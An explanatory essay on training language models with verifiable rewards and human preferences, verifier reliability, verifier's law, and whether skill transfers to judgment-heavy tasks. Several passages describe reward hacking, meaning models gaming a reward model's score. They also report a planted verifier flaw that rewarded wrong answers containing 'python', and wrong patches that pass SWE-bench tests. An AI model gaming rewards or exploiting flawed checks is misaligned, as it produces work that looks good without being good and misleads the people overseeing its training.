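# How training on checkable tasks shapes what AI is good at and what it is used for

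## How models are trained on tasks a program can check

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn part of their skill from tasks that a computer program can check. Writing software suits this kind of training well. For example, a model writes a function that sorts a list of dates, and a test program runs the function on a few hundred lists and shows within seconds whether it passed. Advice on whether to leave a job is a poor fit because the person who took it may wait years to find out how things went, never sees how the other choice would have gone, and could disagree with a friend about what counts as a good outcome.

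A developer can train a model on millions of programming exercises with very little human effort, but has no comparable way to train it to give career advice. Models may therefore end up much stronger at software and mathematics than at advice, strategy or ethics, although the skill may carry over. If it doesn't, people could be harmed in two ways. They may get too little help from AI with work that calls for judgment, because nobody built the tools or because they never thought to ask, or they may get plenty of help that turns out to be bad.

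A task is checkable if a program, called a verifier, can score its result quickly, cheaply and reliably. A task is judgment-heavy if people disagree about what a good result is, or if good results are slow to show, expensive to assess or hard to define in advance. A lot of real work involves both kinds of task.

### One step of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model is trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text and code. This training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge and continues text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model straight out of pretraining, was given the opening "The president of the united states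 in 2006 was". It filled in George W. Bush, then continued through dated news items to a convention on plant varieties. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in a series of later stages called post-training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of these stages. The model makes many attempts at a checkable task, and training pushes it toward the attempts that the verifier accepts. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, used a language model to write 418 puzzle generators for this purpose, each with its own verifier. One of them produces grids like this:

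```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The question asks for the cheapest path from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down, where the cost is the sum of the numbers along the way. (It is 24: straight down the left side, then along the bottom.)

The model writes several answers to this question, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The verifier extracts the final number from each answer, computes the true minimum with a standard algorithm, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the answers that earned a 1 more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats with the next question. Nobody has to write out a correct line of reasoning for the model to copy. For some puzzles, the verifier can also check an answer without being given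 a solution. For example, a few lines of code can confirm a completed Sudoku grid, even though completing one can be hard.

How hard should training push on each answer? A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group and gives it a number, the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

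Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. The same advantage applies to every word of an answer, so if the model reached the right result through a faulty step, training reinforces that step too.

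If all 8 answers are right, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved more generally that, with 1-or-0 rewards, the update from one question is the contrast between its right and wrong answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. That multiplier is 0.5 when the group splits evenly, 0.43 when two of the eight answers are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

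Unanimous groups are common. If a model gets a question right with probability p, a group of eight answers is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% for a question it solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, giving the model nothing to learn from. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a figure of 60.7% for its training run. Developers often use the method proposed in *DAPO* (2025), discarding unanimous groups and sampling until mixed ones fill the batch. This keeps unanimous groups from diluting the update, but generating the discarded answers still uses computing power.

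RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reports an example using Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. The starting model solved none of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of its outputs that were valid Q from 3.1% to 89.1%, but the model still solved only 5.0% of the problems. With worked examples added to some of the training questions and gradually withdrawn, it solved 26.3%.

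They also gave partial credit, such as 0.4 for passing two out of five tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, points out that many goals in science and engineering are matters of degree, such as making code run faster or a material conduct better. A program can score these too if it can measure the quantity.

### How far to trust a verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Some match the final answer against a key. Others run the model's code against tests, or pass a proof to Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Others are language models that judge whether an answer agrees with a reference.

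All of these verifiers make mistakes. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a verifier that compares text may reject one of them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Test suites tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs, an attacker could find a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Even Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a mistranslation of the original problem.

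A verifier's mistakes harm training less than one might fear if they are random. If it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b, so 10% false acceptances and 30% false rejections leave 60% of it. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance varies between models.

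Verifier mistakes do far more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also describe, planted a flaw in a verifier so that it rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. Such flaws can also arise unintentionally. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of small-scale training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

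Good verifiers therefore take work, even for tasks that look easy to check. *UI-Mate* (2026), on models that operate computer programs through the screen, says that the instruction, the starting state of the computer and the test for completion must all agree. At minimum, it requires the verifier to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a finished example. *K2-Horizon* shows why that isn't enough. If the example solution and the verifier derive the answer in the same mistaken way, the example passes but the verifier rejects every correct attempt. The task then looks too hard for any model to solve.

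### Training on human preferences

For work that no verifier can score, developers mostly use an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert credits with the success of ChatGPT. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the one they prefer in each. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the usual version, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one point means about 73%. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

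A reward model predicts which answers raters would prefer, as a measurable proxy for how good the answers are. But raters can prefer an answer because it is long, warm or confident. If training optimizes the main model hard enough for this score, the model learns to produce answers that score higher without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

RLVR grew directly out of RLHF. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Its training set was small, with just under 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems and half were instructions with constraints a program could check. Others had already trained models on mathematics in a similar way.

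In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pretrained model and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers in total. On a 2024 American competition exam for strong high-school students, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek thought this was partly due to pretraining, because the model had seen so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

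The resulting model was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added other training for the public version, including reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training against the reward model risked reward hacking. It set no such limit on the verifiers. DeepSeek also did not expect the method to work for every task soon, and named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

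RLVR needs questions with answer keys or tests, a verifier the model can't exploit, and a model that sometimes succeeds. With those, a developer can keep training as long as there are fresh questions of the right difficulty and money for computing. RLHF works on almost any question for which people can compare answers, but it needs human judgments (or another model's imitation of them), and training has to stop before the model learns to game the score.

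Developers now combine verifiers with reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with verifiers where they existed and, elsewhere, with a reward model that compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. Many developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading open-ended answers, though *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that rubrics are also proxies for answer quality.

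### Why a task can be hard to check

A task can be hard to check for several different reasons. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five criteria for checkability, and a task can fail one while meeting the rest.

Some checks are expensive. A proposed chemical synthesis either yields the compound or doesn't, but someone has to buy the reagents and run it. Other checks are slow. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 essay, relays a common argument about research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. According to this argument, peer review often can't show how important an idea will turn out to be, and only years of later work can. Checks can also be noisy, meaning that a good answer can turn out badly by luck. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance has not made a mistake if it fails to happen, so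 it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

In all these cases people know what success would be, but for some other tasks they don't. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives ethical deliberation as an example of a task with no correct answer to check against. People hold worked-out ethical standards, but these conflict. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) raises the examples of poetry and painting. Poems present a different problem because readers have no agreed standard for them, and few could write down beforehand what would make the next one good.

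*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, offers a rough way to spot such cases. Two experts each write a verifier from the task description. If the task is well specified, any answer that passes one verifier should pass the other. "Make this game more fun" clearly fails this test.

The remedy depends on why a task is hard to check. Developers can pay for more laboratory runs or wait for slow results, and noise averages out over enough cases, much as random verifier errors do. None of these remedies settles an ethical dispute. A developer who pays a thousand raters to score answers about euthanasia will learn quite precisely what those raters think, but not which answers are right. Advice about leaving a job has most of these problems. The outcome takes a long time to appear and depends heavily on luck, and people disagree about how much security is worth giving up for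 interesting work.

### Checkable in training, checkable in use

So far, "checkable" has meant that a program can score millions of attempts during training. A person who receives a single answer instead has to judge whether that answer is good. A task can be checkable in training but not in use, or the reverse.

To train a model to calculate how much weight a wooden beam can bear, a developer can collect thousands of problems with known solutions and have a verifier mark the model's answers. A homeowner who wants to take out a wall has no answer key. They see a number and a page of confident working, and unless they know some engineering, they can't tell whether the working contains an error. Husain (2026), who advises companies on testing AI products, notes in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* that in the worst case users have to redo the work from scratch to verify it. Good training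 may well make the number right more often, but it doesn't help the homeowner check the one they were given.

No program can reliably score a wedding toast, but the best man can read a draft and know within a minute whether it sounds like him. *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties that depend on human judgment, which a person can assess easily, from properties that depend on facts about the world, which take effort to establish. Whether the toast is funny is a property of the first kind, and whether a beam will hold is one of the second.

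Some answers are easy for both a program and a person to check, at least in part. Either can open a link that a model has supplied and see whether the page exists, although deciding whether the page supports the claim takes longer. Career advice is hard for either to check. No verifier can score it during training, and the person who asked can judge whether the reply is clear and sympathetic, but can't judge whether it is right before they have to decide.

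## The view that checkability sets the pace of AI progress

If developers can keep training a model for as long as they have new questions and a reliable verifier, AI should improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to check. In 2025, Jason Wei stated this idea as a rule he calls verifier's law. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

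Wei starts from the fact that checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. Engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. The reverse also happens. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. For Wei, a task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

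- everyone agrees what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the score ranks solutions, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Each later check then takes almost no effort.

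Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computing. He argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best clue to whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could spell out its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. Training now finds programs that nobody could write by hand, so the best clue is whether someone can check the result. For a model to be able to practice a task, he writes, the task must be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one).

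The first condition adds to Wei's list the requirement that a task can be restarted. A peace negotiation either produces a treaty or doesn't, but the negotiators can't restart the talks thousands of times. Karpathy expects progress to be slower in creative and strategic work, and in anything that depends on context and common sense. Progress there has to come from imitating people or from skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

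### What a poor judge does to training

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and 5 of them are good. A test suite accepts every good attempt and 2% of the bad ones. For another task, the developer has no tests and uses a language model as a judge, which accepts 80% of good attempts and 60% of bad ones.

| | Test suite | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempts accepted, out of 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Bad attempts accepted, out of 95 | 1.9 | 57 |
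| Share of accepted attempts that are good | 72% | 6.6% |

Training reinforces whatever work is accepted. Most of the work that passes the test suite is good, but the work the judge accepts is hardly better than the model's unfiltered output, of which 5% is good.

The table makes the judge look slightly worse than it is, because GRPO also pushes the model away from rejected attempts, and the judge rejects bad attempts twice as often as good ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the combined effect. Let J be the share of good attempts a verifier accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. The average advantage of good attempts then exceeds that of bad ones by

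J ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The test suite has a J of 0.98 and a gap of about 3.9, while the judge has a J of 0.2 and a gap of about 0.41, so the judge pushes the model in the right direction roughly a ninth as strongly. In this model of training, any J above zero leads to the same final accuracy, and only the time needed to reach it differs. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks and deliberately corrupted the rewards, the switch from learning to unlearning came at about J = 0, as predicted.

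Real judges have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a mathematics test in which a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives a J of about 0.5. A simple rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, which gives a J of about 0.9. Judges may also become less accurate as the models they grade improve. One judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of bad answers from weak models, but only 17% of those from strong models. If that judge still accepted 80% of good answers, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, and more training would make the model worse.

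Test suites also miss some errors, but this seems less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training on real test suites that accept some wrong programs did not make those programs more common, though it did not reliably eliminate them either.

### Guess and check on a single problem

Wei's favorite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better algorithms. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a verifier, here called an evaluator. The language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, the evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best of those go into the next round.

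One problem of this kind is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a packing, rather than programs that write one down directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best packing so far. A single slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidate packings.

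This method doesn't need generalization. In RLVR, a developer trains a model on some problems so that it will do better on others, and a model that had only memorized the training problems would be useless. With the hexagons, people want the training problem itself solved. The winning program may be worthless for 12 hexagons, but the mathematician still has a packing for 11, which the evaluator has already measured. Most of the language model's guesses can also be bad, as long as the evaluator identifies the rare good one.

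Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched the best known solution to about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat it on 20%. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Georgiev and colleagues used a cheap language model to beat the best published bound on one fairly simple problem for a few dollars. A later Google DeepMind post, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that by May 2026 the system had helped raise the share of cases in which a power-grid model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%, and that a logistics company had used it to make its routes 10.4% more efficient.

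Each of these problems has a numerical score to improve. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best when slightly better attempts earned slightly better scores, and that it sometimes struggled otherwise. They also asked it for a single program that would work for every size of a problem, which was harder but led to some of their most exciting results.

Somebody also has to write the evaluator, and making a task checkable in this way can take expert judgment. For problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, preparation took a few hours at most. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who worked for many months to discover which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They could not write these down at the start because some requirements became clear only when early results violated them.

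### How little each attempt teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives another reason to think that easy checking matters. In pretraining, a model learns from every token (a word or piece of a word), because the text shows what came next. Ord estimates that this provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. In RLVR, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it is graded pass or fail, and that grade provides at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

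A verdict can carry the maximum of 1 bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 5% success rate, even a perfect verdict carries about 0.29 bits, and errors reduce that further. In the 100-attempt example, a verdict on whether an attempt is good carries about 0.23 bits if it comes from the test suite and about 0.006 if it comes from the judge. The developer would need 4 or 5 attempts to gain one bit from the test suite and about 160 to gain one from the judge. If each attempt is long, that difference alone could make training too expensive.

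Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may not absorb all the information available. Partial credit can also carry more than one bit, and some bits are more useful than others. Learning whether a program works, for example, is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks they practice without broadening their abilities, and he criticizes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for presenting it as simply the next thing to scale.

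In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord tried to estimate how fast the returns to reinforcement learning diminish. He used two charts OpenAI had published of its first reasoning model's scores on a mathematics exam. Letting the model use 100 times more computing power to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more computing power.

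Developers could make such large increases at first because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. But xAI, the maker of the Grok models, apparently already used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so another tenfold increase would multiply its total training compute by 5.5. Ord predicted that the industry could make one more tenfold increase without adding much to the total. His November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for a hundredfold increase. After that, he thought, developers might lose the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence.

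A year later, progress has not stalled. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Ord had also assumed that pretraining had stopped improving models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 to calculate that its models' errors in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the same data as evidence that the gains from pretraining are continuing. Ord may have been right when he wrote. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI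 had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem.

His estimate for reinforcement learning itself is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that he read it off a few points on charts whose axes mostly lacked numbers. It adds that better algorithms can make the curve much steeper, and cites a method that improved more than twice as fast as GRPO in small experiments. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether the factor of 10,000 still holds.

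The recovery of pretraining complicates the case for verifier's law. Reinforcement learning clearly matters. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from predicting text. Training a model to predict text doesn't require building a verifier, because each prediction can be checked against the next word, whether the text is about algebra or divorce. But this only checks the prediction against what somebody wrote, so a model can learn to predict advice columns very well without learning which advice is good. OpenAI also measured its progress on its own code, so it is unclear how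 much its models improved at predicting other kinds of text.

### Progress that nobody measures

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because researchers would then mostly see progress on checkable tasks even if AI were improving just as fast at everything else.

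Suppose AI has mastered 60 of 100 checkable tasks and 60 of 100 judgment-heavy tasks. Researchers have built popular benchmarks for 90 of the checkable tasks and 5 of the judgment-heavy ones. If the benchmarked tasks are a fair sample of each kind, AI will have solved 54 benchmarks for checkable tasks and 3 for judgment-heavy tasks. About 95% of the solved benchmarks will be for checkable tasks, even though AI is equally good at both kinds.

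The record of solved benchmarks therefore supports only half of Wei's claim, that researchers tend to solve checkable tasks once they target them. It can't show the other half, that judgment-heavy work lags. Testing that requires measuring such work directly, with expert graders or long follow-up, which is slower and gives noisier results.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu similarly separates easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones, in which the right decision depends on many features of the context and there is no objective measure of the outcome. He estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI cut costs by 20% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 1%. Using early studies of AI at work, he estimates a gain of no more than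 0.66% over ten years, and he argues that even this could be too high because those studies looked at easy-to-learn tasks.

Acemoglu and the critics of Wei both worry that the measured tasks are a biased sample. Acemoglu expects AI to do worse on the unmeasured tasks, while Wei's critics object only that nobody has checked. Acemoglu's assumption is plausible given how training works, but neither his early studies nor the benchmarks can confirm it.

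### A law or a tendency

Wei uses the strong word "proportional" but offers no scale on which one task could be twice as verifiable as another. He also doesn't say how to weigh his five properties when a task has only some of them. The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests that the relationship wouldn't be a straight line on any such scale. Training with a judge whose J is zero doesn't improve the model, however many attempts the judge scores, and training with one whose J is just below zero makes the model worse.

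A model's starting skill also matters. Even with a perfect verifier, the speed of learning on a question in their equation depends only on how often the model already gets it right. Learning is about 12 times slower at a 5% success rate than at 50%, and about 4,000 times slower at 0.1%. Mathematics and code may lead partly because pretraining had already given models a good start in them.

Developers also have to choose to train for a task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can check that code, but recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such limits. Epoch AI offers this as one possible explanation for the exception.

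## The view that skill spreads to work no program can check

Verifier's law would matter much less if training on mathematics and code also made models better at everything else. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner wrote that how far AI progressed over the next couple of years would depend heavily on two questions, one of which was the size of this spillover.

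Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues in detail that AI will get good at judgment-heavy work too, only later. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that every capability the company can measure has so far followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. They suggest that models may fail at research taste for a time and then get good at it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

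Favaro and Clark don't claim that this has already happened. New engineers at Anthropic get tasks, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience they get goals, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. Favaro and Clark think Claude, the company's model, now handles much of the work below that last level but still has large gaps in choosing goals. They also say that more computing power and data may not produce the judgment of a great researcher, though they think progress is unlikely to stall.

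### What Anthropic measured

One of their measures is the success rate of employees' sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days.

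Nobody knew the answer to that problem in advance, but an answer was easy to check, because the jobs either crashed or didn't. "Open-ended" here means hard to specify, so the result of an open-ended task may still be easy to verify. The measure also relies on users to object when something is wrong. If they miss a mistake, or no longer check because they trust the agent, the session can still count as a success.

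The other measure comes closer to research taste. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated an open question, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the model's step and the researcher's. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best from April 2026 won 64%.

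This comparison doesn't show that the newer model has better judgment than the researchers, because it covers moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, each independently picking a good next step 70% of the time. When the researcher picks badly, the model still picks well 70% of the time, so it wins at least 70% of those comparisons. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the best model wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher chose badly and 20% when the researcher chose well, it would win most comparisons overall only if researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time.

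The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments. The sample is small, though. If the two results were independent, the margin of error on this 13-point rise would be about 12 points. The true margin is probably somewhat narrower because the moments were the same.

The judge is a bigger problem. It was given the session's outcome, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it had to estimate what the suggestion would have led to. The result for strong moves suggests that the judge doesn't simply favor whatever a model writes. Newer Claude models could still be winning partly because their proposals are more persuasive to the judge, which is also a Claude model.

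All of this is also technical work that ends in a finding people can look back on, such as the cause of a crash in a training run. Anthropic gives no comparable figures for the kind of judgment in dispute, such as deciding what a team should build next quarter.

Later evidence from the companies is mixed. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for its later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and engineers in AI research and development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's own data for January to August 2026. OpenAI's researchers used agents more across the stages of research and gave them longer and more complex tasks, but agents still rarely did high-level planning. That could mean agents plan badly, or that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

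### Why practice on code might improve judgment

These measurements can show that models are improving at open-ended work, but not that training on checkable tasks is the cause. The argument that it is the cause rests on skills that seem to be general. To finish a long proof or a large program, a model has to plan, check its own work and notice when something has gone wrong. RLVR should strengthen these skills, because attempts that lack them fail more often. Planning a research project or advising on a lawsuit takes the same skills, so models should get better at those tasks too.

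Dario Amodei defended a version of this view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, as he recalls, and getting better at that fiction didn't help much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalize. He remembers that it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a crude form of linear regression, without having seen that exact problem before. Reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, so he expects it to generalize in the same way. He said Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't.

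The comparison with pretraining is weaker than it looks, because the web covers law, cooking and divorce, so broader pretraining gave GPT-2 direct practice at predicting text about those subjects. Adding more checkable tasks to RLVR gives a model no direct practice at judgment-heavy ones. A developer can train on judgment-heavy tasks with a reward model or a rubric, but then faces the problems of training against a proxy.

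Patel raises a different objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Many companies build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that if models were close to learning as people do, they would soon pick up such skills on the job, and there would be little point in teaching them beforehand. Amodei replied that the aim is to give models variety, not to cover every skill, much as nobody expects pretraining to include every possible sentence. Companies may also train these skills directly because it is the quickest way to sell a model that can use Excel, even if the model would have learned eventually. Still, Excel tasks are largely checkable, so if models need special training for them, skill may not spread freely even among checkable tasks.

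Amodei says he has a little fundamental uncertainty about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If progress falls short, he expects the reason to be that models master every verifiable task and many of those skills carry over to other work, but not completely. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, says he is mostly right about generalization but adds that models work less well outside the tasks they trained on.

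The general-skills argument depends mostly on its last step, the claim that a shortage of planning and checking skills is what holds models back on judgment-heavy tasks. These tasks obviously involve planning and checking, but it is much less obvious that models struggle with them because they lack those skills. A model writing code can notice an error when a test fails. To find errors in its advice about whether someone should leave a job, it needs a sense of what would count as an error, which it can't learn from a verifier.

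Suppose a model writes 100 business plans. Of these, 20 are good, 30 would be good except for slips such as a forgotten tax or figures that contradict each other, and 50 rest on a bad idea. Training that removed every slip would raise the number of good plans from 20 to 50. The rise would look much like progress on any other task, but it would stop at 50 because the remaining plans have no slips to fix that would make them good.

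### Ord's reply

Toby Ord replied in June 2026 that there may be two curves. On this view, skill does transfer to work that no program can check, but the improvement is notably smaller and may level off at a lower point. This is milder than his position in a 2025 essay, where he suspected that reinforcement learning did little to broaden a model's abilities.

In a July interview for 80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Toby Ord gave the example of running a cafe. A cafe eventually makes or loses money, but a model learning from that result might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafes first. Ord knows how checkable skills could reach superhuman levels, but thinks there is not much of a theory of how other skills would. Interviewer Rob Wiblin's summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" as a common mistake. People once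 expected that an AI able to prove new theorems would also be able to run a cafe.

Even within mathematics, a machine could have one of the two kinds of skill without the other. Ord imagines a machine that can settle any mathematical statement in a microsecond. If it worked through statements one by one, he calculated, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model had recently disproved a famous conjecture about this problem. Somebody has to decide which statements are worth settling. Somebody also has to invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. In July Ord saw no sign that AI could do this, but he didn't rule out that it might learn to within a year or so.

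Wiblin suggested that models which become superhuman at well-structured tasks might also reach roughly human level at messy ones, where they are weakest, and that could have large consequences. The gap could also close without any transfer if companies paid large numbers of people to grade models' work on long, messy tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, Wiblin cited rough estimates that this might only double the cost of a training run. Ord agreed that these routes were possible.

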